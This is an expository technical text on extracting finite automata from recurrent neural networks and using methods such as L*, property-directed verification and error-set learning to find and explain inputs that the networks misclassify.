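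Suppose the network still answers correctly when noise shifts each hidden value by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. Then the hidden states of $u$ and $v$ must differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in at least one dimension, because otherwise noise could move both to the same point. If all hidden values lie between −1 and 1, at most $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^d$ points can be this far apart, where $d$ is the number of hidden units. The language therefore needs only finitely many states, and gaps separate the groups of hidden states that represent them.

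With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 121 states for two units and about $10^{104}$ for 100 units. So although a noise-tolerant network has a matching automaton, that automaton may be far too big to extract.

The argument applies to whatever language the network recognises, including one the developer did not intend. The even-*a* network that stops counting may still tolerate noise, in which case its three-state automaton exists and contains the fault. The argument does not cover networks whose answers depend on differences too small to survive noise, or networks whose hidden values can grow without limit.

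### Networks that count

An LSTM's memory can grow in this way. It updates each memory value $c$ by

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \hat{c}_t$$

where $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates and $\hat{c}_t$ is a proposed change between −1 and 1. If both gates stay at 1, and $\hat{c}_t$ is 1 for an opening parenthesis and −1 for a closing one, then $c$ is the number of parentheses still open. An Elman network with tanh squeezes every value back between −1 and 1. A GRU takes a weighted average of the old value and a new one in the same range, so it cannot leave the range either.

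Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found in 2018 that LSTMs can count but simple RNNs and GRUs cannot, according to a summary by Merrill and Tsilivis. Marzouk and de la Higuera write in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that simple RNNs can also count if they use ReLU instead of tanh. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

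No finite automaton matches a network that counts without limit. An automaton with $D + 2$ states can follow balanced parentheses to depth $D$, with one state for each depth from 0 to $D$ and one for permanently rejected strings. It wrongly rejects balanced strings nested more deeply. If the network counts correctly, these strings look like faults in the network until the developer runs the network on them.

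Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so every network is technically a finite automaton. But a network whose state consists of ten 32-bit values has $2^{320}$ possible states, and an automaton of that size is too large to help explain the network's behavior.

Trained LSTMs often count badly. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) trained an LSTM on about 22,000 strings of letters and parentheses nested up to five deep. On test strings of up to 200 symbols, its error rate was 0.2 per cent at depth five and 20.7 per cent at depth ten. At depth 20, with strings of up to 1,000 symbols, it was 54.3 per cent, no better than guessing. They also plotted the values inside an LSTM trained on this language and found that the count of open parentheses was mainly in the hidden state, and that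 the values drifted as the string went on.

A drifting counter is a real fault, but no single wrong transition causes it. A finite automaton would have to represent it with many states, each slightly wrong. For LSTMs, Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting a counter automaton (a finite automaton with added counters) instead, but they leave this to future work.

### What a computer can decide about the match

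An exact comparison of network and automaton would remove the need for sampling. Marzouk and de la Higuera studied when one is possible. Their networks are language models that give each string a weight equal to the product of the probabilities of its symbols and of the end of the string. Their results depend heavily on the class of network.

| Question | Network | Automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
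| Do both give every string the same weight? | One ReLU layer, unlimited precision | Weighted or probabilistic | Undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | As above | As above | Not computable |
| Does the automaton accept any string whose weight reaches a threshold? | As above | DFA | Undecidable |
| Do both give the same weight to every string up to length $m$? | As above | Weighted or probabilistic | EXP-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time) |
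| Do the weights differ by more than $c$ on any string? | Any computable activation function; weights sum to 1 over all strings | Probabilistic | Decidable |
| Do they differ by more than $c$ on any string up to length $N$? | As above; also LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision | Probabilistic | NP-hard (no efficient method known) |

The proof in the first row relies on the fact that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Marzouk and de la Higuera take an automaton over a single letter that gives the string of $n$ letters a weight of $1/2^{n+1}$. They build a network that simulates a chosen program as it reads, with one hidden unit that stays at 0 until the program stops and then becomes 1. The network gives each string the same weight as the automaton as long as this unit is 0. The two therefore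 match on all strings exactly when the program never stops, so a general test of equivalence would solve the halting problem.

The simulation needs unlimited precision, because a single hidden unit stores a stack of symbols as the digits of a fraction. A network with 32-bit numbers cannot do this. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every network in the class, but a developer may still be able to verify a particular network.

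Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the yes-or-no version is decidable, that is, whether an algorithm can tell if the strings above a threshold are exactly those that a given DFA accepts. For the ReLU networks in the table, their own argument appears to show that it is undecidable. A DFA that accepts nothing matches such a network exactly when no string reaches the threshold, and checking that is undecidable by the result in the third row.

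A simple algorithm solves the decidable case. It lists strings one by one and adds up their probabilities under both machines. Once both totals exceed $1 - c$, the remaining strings have a total probability below $c$ under each machine, so the two machines' probabilities for any one of them can't differ by more than $c$. This distance is of limited use for debugging because long strings usually have tiny probabilities, so two machines can treat them very differently and still be close.

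The NP-hardness proof also does not cover the deterministic automata that developers usually extract. The network in the proof has no working memory, and the hardness comes entirely from the automaton, which can follow many paths on the same string.

### Whether hidden states cluster by meaning

Since exact comparison is rarely possible, much depends on whether trained networks group their hidden states. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested this on about 500 random regular languages whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a network on 1,000 strings, then trained a classifier, called a decoder, to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state after each symbol.

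Decoding was not very accurate and got worse as the automata grew. More flexible decoders did no better than linear ones, which divide the space with flat boundaries. When Michalenko and colleagues merged the automaton states that the decoder confused most, accuracy rose quickly, and only a few mergers were usually needed. They concluded that the networks represent groups of automaton states rather than single states.

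In Michalenko and colleagues' email example, the first states to merge were two that each read a run of letters at a different place in the address. They interpret this as the network reusing one pattern. But if the hidden states in the two places were identical, the network would have no record of which parts of the address it had already read. Their networks only had to reach a threshold accuracy, so some of the overlap may be the networks' errors rather than a useful abstraction.

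Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) found clearer groups in a larger study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They used 59 regular languages with automata of up to 12 states. They trained 1,416 networks (LSTMs, GRUs, and Elman networks with tanh or ReLU) and kept the 1,350 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. For each network, they recorded about 10,000 hidden states and paired each with the state that the correct automaton reaches on the same prefix.

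To score a clustering, they used the entropy of each cluster. If $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to automaton state $q$, and the automaton has $|Q|$ states, the cluster's ambiguity is

$$-\sum_q p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q$$

A cluster's score is 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all states. The score for the whole clustering is the average of the cluster scores, weighted by cluster size.

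Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the correct states, separated them perfectly in 91 per cent of the networks. K-means clustering, which has no access to those states, did so in only 58 per cent with eight clusters per automaton state. Its ambiguity averaged just 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Mean shift, another clustering algorithm, was perfect in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks at its finest setting, but it sometimes needed 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors, so it barely grouped them.

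States clustered best in GRUs, and linear classifiers separated them perfectly in 88 per cent of those networks. This fits Weiss and colleagues' result that k-means extraction worked much better on GRUs than on LSTMs. States clustered worst in ReLU networks, perhaps because ReLU values have no upper limit.

Muškardin and colleagues also tracked an Elman network, an LSTM and a GRU through training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87, −0.96 and −0.90 respectively. Part of the correlation comes from the measure, which compares clusters with the automaton for the intended language, so these results are not direct evidence that inaccurate networks have messier hidden states.

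For example, suppose the hidden states of the even-*a* network form three perfect clusters, one for each state of its own automaton. Among the fifteen shortest strings, the cluster for state 2 contains *aa*, *aab*, *aba*, *baa* and *aaa*. The correct automaton puts the first four in its even state and *aaa* in its odd state, so this cluster has an ambiguity of 0.72, and the weighted average over the three clusters is 0.24. The clusters describe the network exactly but score poorly because the network follows a different rule from the correct automaton.

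### How a finite machine forms during training

van Rossem and Saxe offer an explanation of why hidden states form groups at all. Suppose that two strings lead to nearby hidden states and need the same answers from then on. If the network already answers correctly after one of them, moving the other's hidden state closer also improves its answer, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. Training can therefore pull the two together until they merge.

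Their simplified model of this process gives two conditions for a merger. The training data must require the same output after both strings for every continuation, and

$$C < N\, G^{\,n-m}$$

$N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings. $G$ is the factor, below 1, by which the untrained network shrinks distances between hidden states at each step, and $C$ is an unknown constant. Mergers are easier with more data, smaller initial weights (which lower $G$) and longer strings. With $G = 0.5$, each extra symbol doubles the right-hand side. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged required the same future outputs, consistent with the first condition.

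When the second condition fails, too few states merge and the network remains a tree, which explains why some of the parity networks performed at chance on long strings. For all binary strings up to length ten, the tree has 2,047 states, counting the one for the empty string. Such a network has no loops, so an extraction method can't find a wrong one.

The first condition suggests how a network could learn a wrong finite rule from incomplete data. If no training string shows that two states need different continuations, the same mechanism could merge them, and the network would then treat them alike on new strings. Van Rossem and Saxe did not test this, and their model assumes that both strings have matching continuations.

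Mergers may also be why longer training made extraction easier for Merrill and Tsilivis. For six of the seven Tomita languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall as training continued, apart from some sudden jumps. They speculate that the weights keep growing and bring the network closer to saturation.

But longer training also changes the network. An automaton extracted from the later version may lack a fault that the deployed version has, or contain a new one.

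### Networks built for extraction

Some researchers avoid the problem by training networks whose states are easy to extract. Wang and colleagues add a step to the usual recurrent update. The network first computes a vector $u_t$ as usual, then compares it with $k$ learned vectors $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, called centroids, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

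The new hidden state $h_t$ is a mixture of the centroids. The lower the temperature $\tau$, the closer the mixture comes to a single centroid. Wang and colleagues prove that, as $\tau$ approaches 0, the network's transitions become those of a DFA if the network has no separate memory cell. The proof therefore covers GRUs but not LSTMs.

Wang and colleagues recovered the correct minimal automaton for five of the seven Tomita languages using state-regularised GRUs. The networks had 50 centroids but used only as many as the automaton needed. The researchers tried only the languages on which an ordinary GRU had reached 100 per cent training accuracy within an hour. This excluded the fifth and sixth, in which a network has to track counts of symbols modulo 2 or 3, much like the even-*a* task.

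Accuracy on practical tasks depends on how discrete the states are. The table gives test error rates for deciding whether a film review is positive and for recognising handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. The regularised networks are LSTMs with peephole connections, which let the gates read the memory directly.

| Network | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
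| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Regularised, mixture of centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Regularised, nearly a single centroid | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Regularised, nearly a single centroid chosen at random | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The soft mixture improved accuracy on both tasks, while the nearly discrete versions, which are closest to an automaton, lost some accuracy. All of these networks keep a memory cell, so the equivalence proof does not cover them. The proof does cover the regularised GRU, but that network had an error rate of 13.6 per cent on the digits and had not converged in the same number of training passes.

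Ginn and colleagues built their networks in order to replace them with finite-state transducers, automata that write an output string as they read, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". They train an Elman network to predict the output at each step. A penalty limits how far the weight matrices can stretch a vector, which encourages the hidden states to settle at fixed points. K-means then groups the hidden states, and a classifier splits any group with conflicting transitions.

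Across 22 languages, the extracted transducers inflected between 38 and 99 per cent of test words correctly. In nine of the languages, they came within five percentage points of handwritten transducers. For Cebuano, both scored 86.5 per cent, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30. The extracted transducers were less accurate at predicting pronunciation from spelling, scoring between 6 and 60 per cent in 15 languages. Ginn and colleagues attribute this partly to letters such as the *c* in "cat" and "cent", whose sound depends on a letter that the network has not yet read.

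These scores compare the transducer's output with the correct words, not with the network's output. They show that extraction can produce a useful program from noisy data, but a transducer can be accurate without making the same mistakes as the network.

So far, guarantees that hold for inputs of any length exist only for very small tasks. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) trains tanh networks to add binary numbers one bit at a time, using a special loss function and, in one case, only 16 example additions. For networks with two, three or four hidden units, the paper proves that the hidden states stay in regions separated by gaps, and that every step maps these regions into their own interiors. Small errors therefore cannot build up, and the network adds numbers of any length correctly. The proof also holds for a range of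 nearby weights, so it does not depend on infinite precision.

All three approaches require training a new network, so a developer cannot use them to explain the errors of a network already in use.

### Wrong rules and no rule

Extraction seems to work best on networks that have learned the right rule and so need no debugging. How serious this limitation is depends on how a network fails.

Extraction does not use the specification, so a stable wrong rule should be no harder to extract than a right rule of the same size. Weiss and colleagues' experiments support this, because L* produced faithful automata even for LSTMs that had learned too many states. Their target languages also came from random automata, so L* did not benefit from any sensible structure in the rules.

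Extraction works much less well when the network has not learned a finite rule, as with van Rossem and Saxe's trees, drifting counters, or perhaps the email network. Weiss and colleagues' least accurate networks may be another example, but their poor results do not come from low accuracy alone, because those networks also had ten input symbols, which makes every L* table larger.

Most studies leave out bad networks, so there is little direct evidence about them. Muškardin and colleagues dropped the 66 networks below 80 per cent accuracy, Merrill and Tsilivis used only perfect ones, and Wang and colleagues extracted automata only for languages that a GRU had already fitted.

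None of these studies planted a known wrong rule in a network and measured how often extraction recovered it. The even-*a* example would make a simple test. A researcher could label training strings with the faulty three-state automaton, train many networks on them, and count how often each extraction method recovers state 2.

Until someone runs such a test, a developer can watch how the number of states changes as the extraction runs longer or uses longer strings. If the number levels off, the network probably follows a finite rule, though not necessarily the correct one, and the automaton's loops are worth checking. If the number keeps growing, the automaton is more useful as a source of test strings than as an explanation of the network.

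## Finding inputs that the network gets wrong

An automaton that is too inaccurate to explain a network can still help find strings to test the network on. If the network accepts a string that the automaton rejects, or the reverse, exactly one of them is wrong, but telling which requires knowing the right answer. Even when they agree, both may be wrong, as the faulty even-*a* network and its three-state automaton are about *aaa*.

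The correct answer for a string has to come from a specification or from a person who knows the task. Once that answer is known, running the network once on the string is enough to tell whether the network gets it wrong.

### Errors that turned up during extraction

Weiss and colleagues came across network errors while extracting automata. They took each string on which the network and the L* automaton differed and checked it against the intended language.

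In 400 seconds of extraction from the email LSTM, the search returned seven strings. The network had wrongly accepted three of them (25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net). It had correctly rejected the other four (@@y.net, 0ch.nom, 9s.not and @cp.net), so the automaton was wrong about those. The search took 1.6 seconds to find 25.net and about eight seconds to find the slowest string. A random search, also given 400 seconds, found no counterexample beyond the valid address that Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

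Finding the three errors is useful because the network had perfect training and test scores, but they are little help in identifying the cause. None of them contains an @ sign, but neither do 0ch.nom and 9s.not, which the network rejects even though they look much like 5x.nem. The extracted automaton was too inaccurate to explain the difference.

On balanced parentheses, most of the strings showed errors in the automaton rather than the network. L* proposed automata that could follow nesting only to some depth, and the search found balanced strings nested one level deeper, which the networks correctly accepted. Weiss and colleagues report no network error among the nine strings from the LSTM. However, the ninth of the ten strings from the GRU was deeply nested and unbalanced, and the GRU wrongly accepted it. The search for this string took 10.7 seconds.

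Random search had little chance of finding this error. With 28 symbols, only one in 614,656 strings of length four is (()), and the random search tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. The search took 32.6 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU and 231.5 seconds to find its third for the LSTM.

Larger test sets do not necessarily remove the problem. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which an LSTM-based network learned to write out numbers as words. It made no errors on 22 million training examples or 2.2 million further examples, but made a few on a new set of 240,000.

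### When random strings are enough

Random strings work well for many networks. Weiss and colleagues also extracted automata for the Tomita languages using only random strings, testing each proposed automaton on up to 1,000 of them. They recovered all seven languages in about ten seconds each. The same approach worked for many of their randomly generated languages. In their main experiment, which combined both kinds of search, random strings supplied the first counterexample for three of the Tomita languages.

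The Tomita languages use only two symbols, and their automata have at most five states, so short random strings soon reach every state and transition. These networks had learned their languages, so the strings were needed only to correct the extracted automaton. The result therefore does not show how well random testing finds rare errors in a network.

How hard it is to find an input that the network gets wrong depends on how often random strings trigger the error. If only one string in a billion does, a developer needs some knowledge of either the network or the task.

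### Writing down what is right

Khmelnitsky and colleagues search for errors against a written specification, which in their method is a finite automaton. They do not require it to describe the task completely. The network only has to accept no string that the specification rejects. If $L(R)$ is the set of strings that the network accepts and $L(S)$ the set that the specification accepts, the condition is

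$$L(R) \subseteq L(S)$$

A partial rule is enough to find errors. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that no finite automaton can fully separate valid from invalid documents in XML, a text format with nested opening and closing tags, but that one can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. For email addresses, the rule "exactly one @" needs only three states, and it would have exposed the network's error on 25.net.

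This condition covers only strings that the network wrongly accepts. To find strings that it wrongly rejects, a developer writes an automaton for strings that the network must accept, swaps the network's accept and reject outputs, and runs the same check with the complement of that automaton. The even-*a* network passes this second check because it never rejects a string with an even number of *a*'s.

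Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that people who train networks often have no formal specification, and that the training set is then the closest substitute. But a search is likely to return strings outside the training set, which has no labels for them.

Sometimes a developer can derive a specification from a few known answers by requiring that small changes to a string leave the answer unchanged. The set of strings within a fixed number of substitutions, insertions or deletions of a given string is a regular language, so an automaton can describe it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on LSTMs for two simple languages. One contains all strings of even length, so substituting one letter for another doesn't change the right answer. The developer still has to know which changes are harmless. The same rule would be wrong for the even-*a* task, where changing a single *b* to an *a*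 should always reverse the answer.

Specifications can also contain mistakes. The email pattern that Weiss and colleagues print requires an address to start with a letter, but they gave the extraction 0@m.com as a valid address, so either the pattern or the example is wrong. The three errors above are errors in either case because the strings have no @, but whether the network classifies a string such as 7x@ab.com correctly depends on whether an address can start with a digit.

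### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compare a specification with each automaton that L* proposes during extraction, instead of waiting for the final automaton. They call this property-directed verification.

1. L* queries the network and proposes an automaton $H$.
2. Search for a string that $H$ accepts and the specification rejects. Both machines are finite, so this search is exact.
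3. If there is such a string, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, report it as an error and stop. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, so give it to L* and return to step 1.
4. If there is no such string, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. If one turns up, give it to L* and return to step 1.
5. If none turns up, report that the network satisfies the specification.

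On the even-*a* network, L* first proposes the two-state automaton. This automaton is identical to the specification, so step 2 finds nothing. Suppose the random sample in step 4 contains *babaabb*. This string has three *a*'s, so the network accepts it and the automaton rejects it. L* then proposes the three-state automaton with the faulty loop, and step 2 now finds a string that this automaton accepts and the specification rejects. If the search tries shorter strings first, that string is *aaa*. The network also accepts *aaa*, so the procedure reports it.

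In this run, *babaabb* was already an error, but the published procedure does not compare the strings from step 4 with the specification. Adding that comparison would let it stop one round earlier. The extra round is useful, though, because it replaces a random seven-symbol string with the shortest error.

Checking early also limits the effect of a poor automaton. Ruling out a spurious counterexample takes one run of the network, and L* can use the counterexample to improve its next proposal. If the automaton matches the specification but the network does not, the fault goes undetected only if the random strings in step 4 also miss it.

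### What a clean result guarantees

Every error that the procedure reports is a real error in the network. If the procedure reports that the network satisfies the specification, then with confidence at least $1-\gamma$, the probability that the network wrongly accepts a random string is below $\varepsilon$.

The argument has two parts. Step 2 has shown that the specification accepts everything $H$ accepts. Any string that the network wrongly accepts must therefore lie outside $H$, and step 4 would count it as a disagreement. It remains to bound the probability of a disagreement. If that probability were $\varepsilon$ or more, $m$ random strings would all miss it with a probability of at most

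$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

Because the procedure may reach step 4 several times, it allows a smaller risk each time: $\gamma/2$ at the first check, $\gamma/4$ at the second, and so on, which add up to less than $\gamma$. After $n$ earlier checks, the required number of strings is

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + (n+1)\ln 2\right)$$

Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to 0.0005 in their main experiment. The first check then needs about 2,000 × (7.60 + 0.69), or 16,600 strings, and each later check needs about 1,400 more than the one before.

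For plain random testing, they use the formula $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which gives 16.6 million strings, a thousand times as many. (The journal paper's proof swaps $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ here, but this changes no result because the two are equal in every experiment.) The formula comes from a bound for estimating any error rate to within $\varepsilon$. To conclude from a sample without errors that the rate is below $\varepsilon$, a tester needs only $\ln(1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$ strings, or about 15,200. A developer who only wants the guarantee therefore does not need to extract an automaton.

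The guarantee also applies only to the distribution from which the random strings are drawn. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw each symbol independently and end the string with a fixed probability at every step. For parentheses mixed with letters, almost none of these strings would be deeply nested, so the GRU that accepted a deeply nested unbalanced string could easily pass. A guarantee about users' inputs requires a sample of those inputs.

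### The 138 test cases

To compare the approaches, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each until its training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. They made up to five specifications per network by turning some of the automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones, which gave 138 specifications. Each specification is more permissive than the language the network was meant to learn, accepting every word in it, so any violation is a real mistake. Every run had a ten-minute limit.

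| Method | Specifications for which it found an error | Average time | Average length of the error | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Extracting first was the worst option. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for property-directed verification, and most of the effort went into describing parts of the network that were irrelevant to the specification.

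The comparison with random testing is closer than the average times suggest. If the averages cover all 138 runs, at most two of the 16 random tests that found no error can have completed their 16.6 million strings, since three would raise the average above 286,063 strings. The rest must have reached the ten-minute limit. The random tests that did find an error took roughly 25 to 35 seconds on average. Much of the speed gap therefore comes from the large sample that random testing had to complete before it could stop.

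Random testing also found errors for at least 13 specifications where property-directed verification found none. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows errors with a total probability below 0.0005. The random tests ran the network on far more strings, so they were more likely to find rare errors.

The main advantage of property-directed verification in this experiment is that it finds shorter errors. A developer can follow the state trace of an 11-symbol string by hand, but in a random string of 111 symbols, most of the symbols may be irrelevant to the error. Deleting symbols from the random strings for as long as the error remains might reduce this difference, but the experiment did not include this step.

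The number of errors found depends heavily on how the random strings in step 4 are generated. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods in a second experiment on the same benchmarks, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. They found 94 errors using independent random symbols and 109 using strings generated from the current automaton. They found only 30 by searching for strings on which the network's output was close to the boundary between accepting and rejecting. They suggest that a better scoring function could improve this search.

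The search by Weiss and colleagues gained from access to the network's hidden states, whereas the scoring function here used only the network's uncertainty about its answer, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muskardin and Pill also use the current automaton to guide their tests, without access to the network's inner structure.

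No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with random testing. Wickramasinghe and colleagues presented a faster search in 2025 that could replace step 4, but they measured how well the automata matched the networks rather than how many network errors the search found.

### From one error to a family of errors

When the network misclassifies a string, a developer can use the loops of the extracted automaton to investigate whether the network has misjudged one odd string or follows a wrong rule. If the string's path through the automaton includes a loop, the automaton predicts that repeating the loop will produce more errors, and the developer can test that prediction on the network.

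Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated this test. For an error $w$, they consider every way of splitting it into a first part $w_1$ and a second part $w_2$. They run the extracted automaton and the specification side by side on $w_1$ and look for a string $\ell$ that brings both machines back to the states they are in. They then run the network on

$$w_1\,\ell^n\,w_2 \qquad \text{for } n = 1, \ldots, 100$$

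If more than 20 of these strings are errors, they call the result a faulty flow.

In the even-*a* example, *aaa* splits into *aa* and *a*. After *aa*, the extracted automaton is in state 2 and the specification is in its even state. Reading *aa* again returns both to the same states, so the strings to test are *aa*(*aa*)$^n$*a*. They contain 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 203 *a*'s. The network wrongly accepts all of them.

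A single *a* would not work as the loop because it leaves the extracted automaton in state 2 but moves the specification from even to odd. Repeating it would produce errors only half the time.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues found faulty flows for 81 of the 109 errors. In their example, the error was *abcee*, where *abce* formed a loop, and the network wrongly accepted (*abce*)$^n$*e* for every $n$ from 1 to 100. About three quarters of the errors therefore belonged to a large family, which suggests wrongly learned rules rather than isolated mistakes. The loops also correctly predicted the network's answers on strings far longer than the original error, which is narrow but useful evidence that the automata are faithful.

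But a faulty flow does not necessarily contain the cause. The letter *b* changes nothing in the even-*a* network or its specification, so all 100 strings of $b^n$*aaa* are errors and it is a faulty flow too. A developer who saw only this flow might suspect that long runs of *b* cause the errors. The automated test accepts both flows, and someone has to look at the automaton to notice that only *aa*(*aa*)$^n$*a* repeats the faulty transition. The 81 errors are therefore errors that generalise, and the number with a known cause may be smaller.

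### People who never met

The experiment closest to practical use concerned contact tracing. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used seven public datasets that record who met whom, and when, in places such as schools, hospitals and offices. A sequence of people is valid if each person met the next and the meetings happened in that order, so that an infection could have passed along the chain. The team trained one LSTM per dataset to recognise valid sequences of 5 to 15 people, and the LSTMs averaged 99 per cent accuracy on test data.

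The specification ignored the times and accepted any sequence in which each person had met the next at some point. A violation therefore means the network accepted a contact between two people who never met. This could lead to a warning for someone who was never at risk.

All three methods found an error in all seven networks. Property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds on average and random testing took 0.48, while extracting an automaton first took 656. Every error from property-directed verification consisted of two people, and the link between them was the contact that the network had wrongly accepted. Errors from random testing contained about 13 people on average, mostly because one contained 71. The other six contained between two and seven.

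The automata behind these short errors had only two states, too few to describe a network that tracks who met whom, but they supplied short strings to try. A developer could find the same errors by running the network on every pair of people. For 100 people, that is 10,000 strings, fewer than a single statistical check requires. The training sequences also all had at least five people, so a wrong answer on a pair, though still an error under the specification, may have a different cause from errors on longer sequences.

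### Learning only the errors

Property-directed verification learns the network's whole language, although the developer is interested only in the network's errors. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead apply L* to the set of errors, which produces an automaton that describes them. When L* queries a string, their method runs the network on it, checks it against the specification, and answers yes only if the network accepts the string and the specification rejects it.

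The specification for this approach only has to classify one string at a time, so it can be an ordinary program, a grammar for nested parentheses or even another network. Property-directed verification needs a finite automaton as its specification, because step 2 has to search all strings at once.

The errors of the even-*a* network are the strings with an odd number of *a*'s greater than one. L* begins by checking the empty string, *a* and *b*. None of them is an error, so the first proposed automaton has one state and rejects everything. Random testing then finds an error such as *aaa*, and L* builds an automaton with four states, for strings with no *a*, one *a*, a larger even number of *a*'s, and a larger odd number. Only the last state accepts, so a reader can easily see from the automaton which strings the network gets wrong.

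If the final automaton accepts at least one string, the network certainly has an error, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has returned yes, and the string in that query is a confirmed error. The automaton is still an approximation, so some of the other strings it accepts may not be errors. If the automaton accepts nothing, the guarantee is statistical, as before.

The first automaton in the example also shows a weakness of the method. When the shortest strings contain no errors, L* has nothing to learn from until random testing finds one, and if it finds none, the method stops with an automaton that accepts nothing. Property-directed verification can do better in such cases, because an automaton that imitates the network may predict an error that random testing missed. The parentheses GRU is a likely example, since its error was found only after L* had learned to follow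 several levels of nesting.

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, report a larger set of experiments with the method, including one that shows how misleading spurious counterexamples can be. They trained a network to 99.91 per cent accuracy on 200,000 sequences from a model of a car's cruise control. They then checked the rule that the driver can brake only after accelerating, with no other braking in between. When they extracted an automaton first, seven of 15 runs finished within 200 seconds, and five of those seven automata broke the rule. But the network rejected all the resulting counterexamples. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million random sequences for each of the five automata and found no violation that the network accepted. Learning the errors directly took less than a second per run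 and found no errors.

In another experiment, Mayr and colleagues trained a network on sequences of actions in an online shop and deliberately added sequences that broke two rules: customers cannot buy with an empty cart, and they cannot click "buy" twice in a row. The network learned these errors too and scored 100 per cent on 16,000 test sequences. The method found the first violation of the empty-cart rule within four seconds on average, and the first repeated click on "buy" within 37 to 81 seconds, depending on the settings.

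Completing the automaton of errors took longer, usually several minutes, but it gave a clue to the cause. For the empty-cart rule, the automaton showed that violations occurred whenever a customer opened a session and viewed the list of products. One error sequence consisted of opening a session, viewing the products and buying. A developer could then search the training data for sequences with the same steps. The experiment comes close to the missing test of whether extraction recovers a planted wrong rule, but it covers only one network and two rules.

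Learning the errors can also work when extraction from the network fails. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to recognise human DNA sequences that contain a TATA box, a short stretch near the start of a gene that is rich in the bases A and T. Every attempt to extract an automaton from this network ran out of time. Learning the errors directly finished every time, taking between five seconds and 14 and a half minutes, and found no sequence without a TATA box that the network accepted. But a network that rejected every sequence would also pass this check, so the result does not show that the network recognises TATA boxes when they are present.

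A network known to make errors can also pass most checks. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on two kinds of nested brackets, and it got about 0.35 per cent of its test strings wrong. They checked it against the grammar five times at each of three settings. At each setting, at least three runs finished within 300 seconds, but only one found a violation.

### Rules taken from the data

Without a written specification, a developer may be able to find a rule in the data. Mayr and colleagues did this with a network that monitors the logs of a distributed file system, in which each entry has one of 29 message types. They trained the network to predict the next message in normal logs. It classifies a log as normal if the product of the predicted probabilities of the log's messages is above 0.0000002. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never classified an abnormal log as normal.

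Some message types never occurred in the normal training logs, so the rule to check was that any log containing one must count as abnormal. Every run of the method found violations of this rule, the first within six seconds on average. The automaton of errors showed that the network could classify a log as normal even when one of the first two messages was of one of these types.

Classifying logs by total probability may explain this. Each message multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long logs have a low probability even when nothing is wrong. A log of two messages can stay above the threshold even if one of them is very unlikely. If that is the cause, the developer should make the threshold depend on the log's length rather than retrain the network.

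The violations are faults only if the rule is correct. A message type that is missing from a few thousand normal logs may be a sign of trouble, or it may just be rare. The method can prove that the network breaks the rule, but an engineer who knows the file system has to decide whether the rule is correct.

A developer can also compare a network with a second network instead of a specification. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita language, in which both symbols occur an even number of times, and another on only part of that language. Both passed a check that they accept only strings in the full language. The method then learned the set of strings on which the two networks differ, which included the empty string, rejected by the second network. After a repair, a developer could use the same comparison to find strings that the old and new networks classify differently,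 but would have to judge which changes are improvements.

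## Measuring test coverage and predicting errors from abstract states

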